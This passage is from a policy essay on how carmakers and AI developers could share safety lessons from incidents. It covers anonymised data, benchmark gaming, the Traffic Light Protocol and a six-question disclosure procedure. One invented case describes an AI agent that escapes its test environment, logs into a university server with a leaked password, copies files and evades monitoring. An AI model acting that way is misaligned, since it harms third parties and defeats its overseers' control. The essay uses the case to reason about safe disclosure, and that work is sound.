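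Publishing the records with only the names removed would be riskier. The Transportation Research Board cites research on phone locations in which four points in place and time were enough to single out 95 percent of people. A car's route could be similarly revealing.

Approved answers can also reveal a company's data when they are combined. If a researcher learns that five companies had 930 near-crashes and then that four of them had 710, she knows the fifth had 220. The host can prevent this by keeping a log of past questions and refusing any new one whose answer, combined with earlier answers, would reveal a single company's figure. It may then have to refuse some legitimate questions, particularly in an industry with only a few large fleets.

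The companies still have to trust the host, but technology can reduce how much trust they need. A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that shields data from the machine's owner, and homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with records it can't read. One interviewee called homomorphic encryption the "holy grail" of data privacy but said it was computationally intensive, and his company was working on hardware to speed it up. These methods protect the records during the calculation, but someone might still work out private information by subtracting one published answer from another.

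Sandhaus and colleagues want universities to act as intermediaries. A company would give researchers limited data for a specific safety purpose, and the researchers would publish their work openly and in enough detail for others to repeat it. Several interviewees were more willing to share with academics than with other outsiders, because this would improve their company's reputation while limiting its exposure to competitors. Universities also don't compete with carmakers, and they employ people who can analyse the data.

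Openness is also the main difficulty. Sandhaus and colleagues urge academics to refuse any agreement that lacks a commitment to publish a dataset adequate for others to check the results. A company that fears revealing its labels may refuse. The two sides could compromise by publishing scenarios and combined results while other approved researchers check the analysis inside the secure environment. The public would get less than Sandhaus and colleagues want, but considerably more than it gets now.

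Universities have their own interests, since researchers need data for their careers and may hesitate to criticise the company that supplies it. Some interviewees also complained that academic research wasn't transparent enough. A public university in the United States may also have to answer open-records requests, so it would need to know what it could keep secret before it accepted the data. A university can host a shared safety resource, as Warwick does, but the scenarios Warwick holds are less sensitive than companies' raw crash recordings.

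### Competing on the same test

Companies can also keep their data private and let others judge the results. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that carmakers help build standard simulators for assessing safety, and compare this to AI developers competing on public benchmarks while keeping their training data closed. Each carmaker would run its system through the same situations and report how often it crashed, without having to show anyone its recordings or labels.

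A common test could also give companies a reason to share. A company that has trained its cars to avoid fallen riders would benefit from adding that scenario, because it would score well and its rivals might not. For the same reason, companies would prefer to leave out situations their cars handle badly, which could weaken the test. Regulators or researchers would therefore need the power to add scenarios that no company had volunteered.

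Public tests can reveal weaknesses that ordinary driving data miss. CODA is a public dataset of rare objects and situations from real roads. Sandhaus and colleagues cite related research in which average recall, a measure of how many objects the software finds, fell to 12.8 percent when the training data contained too few such cases. Any company can use CODA to look for the same weakness without publicly admitting that it has one.

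Once a test is public, engineers can tune a system to pass it. Suppose a car avoids a crash in 98 of 100 published scenarios but in only 80 of 100 new ones with slightly different speeds and distances. The published score then partly reflects preparation for the test and overstates how well the car avoids crashes. This can happen without cheating if engineers keep fixing whatever lowers the score.

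Examiners can make a test harder to game by publishing the type of situation and choosing the exact values later. Similarly, each Safety Pool scenario has ranges, and software picks values that are likely to expose a failure. Khastgir rejects the idea of a "golden set" of scenarios for every vehicle, because a slow shuttle and a motorway lorry face different dangers. But if every system takes a different test, passengers can't compare the scores directly. A small common section for vehicles that do similar work would allow some comparison, and a larger varied section would check that the results hold more generally.

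Keeping some scenarios secret would also help, although a company that can retake the test often enough will learn what is in it. Other companies can't learn from secret scenarios, so examiners should publish them once they have served their purpose and replace them with new ones. Op den Camp and de Gelder add that tests should include both ordinary and hard situations, since a car that handles fallen riders well could still follow other vehicles too closely.

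### Why companies might not use better tools

A scenario without the company's name and sensor data still reveals the failure mode, because that is the lesson the company is sharing. A rival that receives the fallen-rider scenario will suspect that another company's car failed it. If only one robotaxi company operates in cities with many motorcycles, the rival may guess which company it was. An injured rider's lawyer could also use the submission as evidence that the company knew about the danger.

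A library can reduce this risk by mixing companies' scenarios with others taken from insurance claims or invented by engineers, so that a submitted scenario doesn't prove that a car failed. It can also let a company repair its cars before submitting a scenario, though a long delay leaves other companies' cars exposed to the hazard. Some disclosure is hard to avoid, because other companies can't test for a hazard that nobody has described to them.

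Companies' lack of a motive to share is a more serious problem. Sandhaus and colleagues found that companies rarely share safety-critical data even though tools for doing so exist, and they consider incentives a bigger obstacle than technology. Suppose a company values the design knowledge it would reveal by sharing a lesson at 4, the competitive advantage it would lose at 2, and the lessons it would receive in return at 3. Sharing leaves it with a net loss of 3. A tool that cuts the first loss from 4 to 0.5 turns this into a gain of 0.5. But if the company receives nothing in return, it loses 2.5 even with the tool, so it has no commercial reason to use it.

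Better tools therefore matter most when a company already has something to gain from sharing, such as credits, a better reputation or permission to operate. The University of Warwick expects British regulators to use Safety Pool when they approve automated vehicles, which would give manufacturers a strong reason to study its scenarios but not necessarily to contribute their own. A regulator could require a scenario with every report of a serious crash. Sharing near-crashes would still depend on rewards, because a regulator can't easily demand a scenario for an event that only the company knows about.

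## A procedure for sorting safety knowledge, applied to two incidents

Even with good tools for sharing lessons, somebody has to decide which parts of a lesson to share outside the company, and with whom. Sandhaus and colleagues want researchers to help policymakers separate "safety-essential knowledge", which companies should share, from "competitive design insights", which they may keep private. They don't explain how to tell the two apart, and they leave the conditions for sharing to future work.

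Some of the most valuable safety knowledge can reasonably be classed as either public or private. For example, one interviewee's label for people lying on the ground is essential to safety, because a car that doesn't recognise a fallen cyclist may run her over. The label is also a design insight that rivals may have missed.

### The Traffic Light Protocol

Cybersecurity teams avoid this problem by sorting information according to who may see it. A British government centre created their system, the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), in 1999. FIRST, an association of security incident response teams, now maintains it and released version 2.0 in August 2022. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* gives the system's purpose as encouraging more sharing of sensitive information.

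SecurityWeek summarises the protocol's four labels. TLP:RED information is for the individual recipient only. Recipients may share TLP:AMBER information with people in their own organisation and its clients who need to know it, TLP:GREEN information with their wider community, and TLP:CLEAR information with anyone. Suppose an engineer discovers a way to unlock robotaxis remotely. She could send the details to one person at the lock's manufacturer under TLP:RED, tell the operators of fleets that use the lock under TLP:AMBER, warn the industry under TLP:GREEN, and publish under TLP:CLEAR once a fix is available.

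The source of the information chooses the label. In the protocol's first version, FIRST required recipients to get the source's explicit permission before sharing information more widely than the label allowed. This works well for organisations that volunteer warnings about attackers, because they would stay silent if they couldn't control who received the warnings. It works less well when a company reports its own failure, because the company may choose TLP:RED to avoid embarrassment.

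### Tiers for AI

Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured sharing general insights widely and sharing detailed scenarios and numbers only with trusted technical bodies. They thought the structure of a risk model, such as which events lead to which harms, was often more useful to others than the numbers, which are more sensitive and may not apply elsewhere. If they are right, companies can often share the more useful part of a risk model at less risk.

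*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) proposes varying the detail in a report on an AI agent depending on whether it is for the public, researchers reproducing the incident, or a court. It also proposes replacing narratives with standard categories, each broad enough to cover several reports. These categories protect privacy but can hide the lesson. In Tesla's fence crash, for example, only the narrative revealed the remote operator's role.

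*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes four levels of publicity for outside reviews of AI companies: no disclosure, a statement that the review took place, a summary and a detailed report. These levels don't specify which findings should be made public.

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes the fullest scheme. Researchers would publish their evidence in full, publish it with redactions, show it to vetted outsiders, or announce that it exists and release it later. Navaie compares this to drug companies, which publish trial protocols and side effects but not their manufacturing methods. The scheme covers research claims rather than incidents, and Navaie says it still needs validation.

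### Six questions

Six questions can combine these ideas into a procedure. The procedure is a synthesis, and no regulator or standards body has adopted it. A company begins by listing what it learned as separate items, because a single label for the whole file would keep everything as secret as its most sensitive page. It then asks the following about each item:

1. Could others cause or suffer the same harm without this knowledge? If not, the company may keep it. If so, the company should share it in some form.
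2. Could someone use it to do harm? An attacker might exploit a weakness, or a stranger might harass a crash victim whose name appears in the file.
3. Does it reveal costly design work that the lesson does not need? Almost every failure reveals something about a design, so the company can object only to revealing more than others need to prevent the harm.
4. Can it be split? If an item is dangerous or reveals too much, the company separates the sensitive part and asks the first three questions again about each part.
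5. Who is the smallest audience able to act on it? Sensitive material that others still need goes to that audience. Material that is not sensitive goes to the public.
6. When should protection end? The company names a date or an event, such as a repair, much as American chemical law puts a ten-year limit on most secrecy claims.

Embarrassment and the risk of a lawsuit are not reasons for secrecy under this procedure. Safe harbours can address the fear of lawsuits separately.

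### A robotaxi strikes a fallen cyclist

In one hypothetical incident, a cyclist slips on tram tracks at dusk and falls to the ground 20 metres ahead of a robotaxi travelling at 40 km/h. With a half-second delay and firm braking, the car could stop in about 18 metres. But its software, which had tracked her as a cyclist, reclassifies her as debris once she falls. The car brakes late and breaks her leg. Engineers repair the fault, then search the company's archive and label 3,000 clips of people on the ground to improve the software further.

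| What the company has | Why others need it | What it gives away | Who should receive it | When protection ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The facts of the crash | People who share the road need to judge the risk | The cyclist's identity, unless the company removes it | The public | No protection, except for her identity |
| The failure mode and a scenario for testing it | Other cars may make the same mistake | Little beyond the lesson | The public | No protection |
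| Video, lidar and logs | Investigators must check the company's account | Sensor design and bystanders' faces | The regulator and the cyclist | Review when the investigation closes |
| A description of the repair | Rivals can use the idea | Little beyond the lesson | The public | No protection |
| The code and trained model | Rivals' cars couldn't use them directly | Years of design work | The company, with inspection by the regulator | No set date |
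| The 3,000 labelled clips | Rivals could train their software on them | Months of labelling | Disputed | Disputed |

The interviewee's label no longer has to fit one category. The company publishes the idea of looking for people on the ground, because that idea is part of the failure mode, but keeps the software that finds them private.

The clips are harder to sort, because people could reasonably disagree about whether they are a necessary part of the lesson. Suppose a rival's software fails to recognise 10 of every 100 fallen people. Its engineers cut that to 4 by using the published scenario, and could cut it to 1 by training on the clips. A cyclists' group would argue that the clips are essential, because with them the software would recognise three more of every 100 fallen people. The company would reply that the rival already knows what to look for and can pay for its own labelling.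 It might add that it won't label the next 3,000 clips if it has to give them away.

Both sides could accept all these figures and still disagree about how much work a company owes to people outside its own cars. The time a rival would need to collect similar clips ought to matter. A company has a good case for keeping clips that a rival could collect in a month. But if collecting them would take three years, people would get hurt in the meantime, and the company should have to share them with other carmakers for payment, much as American pesticide law requires for some safety studies. The company could also put the clips in a pool open only to contributors.

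### An AI agent leaves its test environment

In the second invented incident, a developer gives an unreleased model a programming task in a closed test environment. The task turns out to be impossible. The model discovers that the service it uses to download software also forwards requests to the open internet. It finds a password posted online, logs in to a university's server and copies some files. The developer's monitoring software misses all this, and engineers notice it in the logs four days later.

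| What the developer has | Why others need it | What it gives away | Who should receive it | When protection ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent did to the university | The university must secure its server, and others need to judge the risk | A way into the server, until the university secures it | The university and the regulator at once, then the public | When the server is secure, or after a short deadline |
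| The failure mode: an agent with an impossible task looked for a way out | Other agents may do the same | Little beyond the lesson | The public | No protection |
| The exact route through the download service | Other developers may use the same service | A method of escape or attack | The service's maintainers and other developers that use it | When a fix is out, or after a fixed deadline |
| How often the monitoring misses forbidden actions | Customers and officials need to judge the safeguards | Very little | The public | No protection |
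| The monitoring rules | Reviewers need to check the repair | Ways to evade the monitoring | The regulator and an outside evaluator | When the developer replaces the rules |
| Full transcripts | Reviewers need to check the explanation | Text that rivals could train on, and the university's data | The regulator and an outside evaluator | Review after a year |
| A training change that made the agent more persistent | Rivals may train their models the same way | A method that improves performance | Disputed | Disputed |

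The monitoring appears twice because the failure rate and the rules carry different risks. Similarly, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) describes general accounts of how a company aligns its models as mostly safe to publish, but warns that details of specific safeguards could expose weaknesses.

The dispute about the training change is mainly factual. If rewarding persistence caused the escape, other developers need to hear about it before they do the same. If any capable agent would have found the open connection, the change isn't part of the lesson and the developer may keep it private. The developer could find out by training two small models, one with the change and one without, and giving both an impossible task in a secure environment. Until the developer has the results, the regulator and an outside evaluator should know about the change.

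If the change did matter, the developer could warn rivals without giving its name. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an evaluator's list, includes two incidents that companies shared anonymously. But anonymity offers the developer little protection if it is the only company known for that kind of training.

### Who should prove what, and to whom

The company should have to justify withholding the facts of an injury, a failure mode or a warning to a victim, because it has the evidence and outsiders can't challenge documents they haven't seen. For code, trained models and labelling tools, whoever wants them should have to justify the request, because the safety lesson can usually be understood without them.

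Dangerous information, such as an attack method, should stay secret while the reviewer decides, because nobody can undo its publication. The company should still bear the burden of proof and face a deadline. Otherwise, it could keep the information secret by prolonging the dispute.

Navaie says a justification for withholding dangerous information should state who could misuse it and how, how likely and serious the harm is, whether redaction or restricted access would help, what level of access applies, and when the restriction will be reviewed. A committee would refuse any restriction whose justification lacked one of these. A public log would record the type of material withheld, the level of access, the review date and the names of the committee members. Anyone could challenge the decision, and at least half of the committee hearing the challenge would be new to the case.

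Navaie's committee includes the study's lead researcher. In an incident, the equivalent would be a company employee voting on whether to reveal the company's failure, so the company should present its case but have no vote. For legally required reports, the regulator can decide, as NHTSA's chief counsel already does for crash reports. Appeals should go to a court or an independent panel, because regulators may also prefer to hide their failures. For voluntary schemes, the data intermediary could appoint the reviewers.

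### What the wrong label costs

A company that wrongly keeps safety knowledge secret can share it later, but people may get hurt in the meantime. Suppose the robotaxi company hides its failure mode for six months, while rival fleets with the same fault together drive 20 million miles a month. If they meet a fallen person once every 2 million miles and hit one in twenty of them, they will injure three people before they learn of the fault.

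If a reviewer instead published the robotaxi's code by mistake, the company could lose part of its lead and invest less in the next improvement, while other cars would become only slightly safer. In the agent case, the worst error would be to publish the escape route before the repair, because attackers could use the route immediately.

Companies and officials are more likely to notice the harm from sharing too much than the harm from sharing too little. A company sees when a rival copies its work, and complains to the regulator. But a cyclist injured by a different company's car cannot know that an unpublished report could have prevented the injury. Decision-makers who respond only to complaints will therefore keep too much secret, which is another reason to make companies justify withholding failure modes.

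### Companies will game the categories

A company could call an embarrassing failure mode a design secret, or describe it so vaguely that nobody could test for it. It could also mix public facts with engineering details and insist that the two can't be separated. A company can even try to protect a whole file with one confidentiality claim, as Tesla did with its Cybercab file.

Random audits would catch some false labels. If an auditor checks one in ten withheld items, a company that has mislabelled 20 of them has an 88 percent chance of having at least one of those checked, compared with 27 percent for a company that has mislabelled three. Audits therefore deter routine abuse better than they deter a company that hides one very damaging fact. A regulator could respond to a serious false label by reviewing everything the company has withheld.

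An audit of labels cannot find an item the company never listed. This is a problem for voluntary schemes, in which the company also decides what counts as an incident. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026 with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour, is useful but leaves that choice to OpenAI. GovAI's proposal that the law specify which data developers must preserve would help, because an investigator could compare the company's list with the logs. A victim's own records provide another check.

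*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* warns that pressure to publish may also discourage developers from examining their own practices closely. Sending the more sensitive findings only to regulators reduces this risk, though the paper notes that regulators may still find the practices inadequate. As with driver-assistance crashes, raw incident counts can also make the most open companies look the least safe. Of the 24 incidents that *Documented AI Agent Incidents* took from public sources, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about its models. That probably reflects Anthropic's openness more than how its agents compare with others.

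Navaie sees the same problem in voluntary adoption, since a laboratory that is alone in accepting outside checks takes on burdens that its competitors avoid. A legal duty on all laboratories would remove most of that disadvantage. Companies would still game the categories to some extent, but the procedure would require them to make specific claims that somebody could check, whereas now they withhold information without giving reasons.

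### Small firms cannot bear the work

A large developer has lawyers and security staff to sort each item, but at a start-up the three engineers who would do the sorting may also be needed to repair the fault. Exempting small firms would be simple but would miss real dangers. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available AI models running on local machines could power a worm, a program that spreads from one device to the next. Somebody could build such a worm without training a frontier model or having a large company's revenue.

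A better approach is to reduce the work. Regulators could publish standard answers for common items, so that firms argue only for exceptions. In the robotaxi case, standard answers would probably settle everything except the clips, cutting the work from six days to one if each item takes a day to argue. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) suggests that details that are hard to assess at first, such as the number of people harmed, could be optional or reported later. Navaie would also ask for less evidence when less is at stake, so a harmless failure in an early experiment wouldn't need a committee.

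Small firms could share the remaining cost. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes an information-sharing centre for AI, which could anonymise incidents and control who sees them. Insurers might pay for some of the work too. Neely points out that fire insurers funded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical products, long before American workplace law adopted such testing. Those insurers had a direct financial interest in knowing what would burn, and insurers of AI agents or robotaxis have a similar interest in knowing how those systems fail.

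Trajectory Labs, the evaluation firm whose agents probed Epoch AI's website, has shown that a small organisation can publish a detailed account of its own failures. But an evaluator gains credibility by doing this, while a start-up with one product could lose its only customer. The fairest arrangement for such a start-up would be to tell victims and the regulator immediately, but wait a few weeks to publish the failure mode, until it has a fix to announce. If its rivals' products might have the same fault, the regulator should warn them during those weeks without naming the firm.
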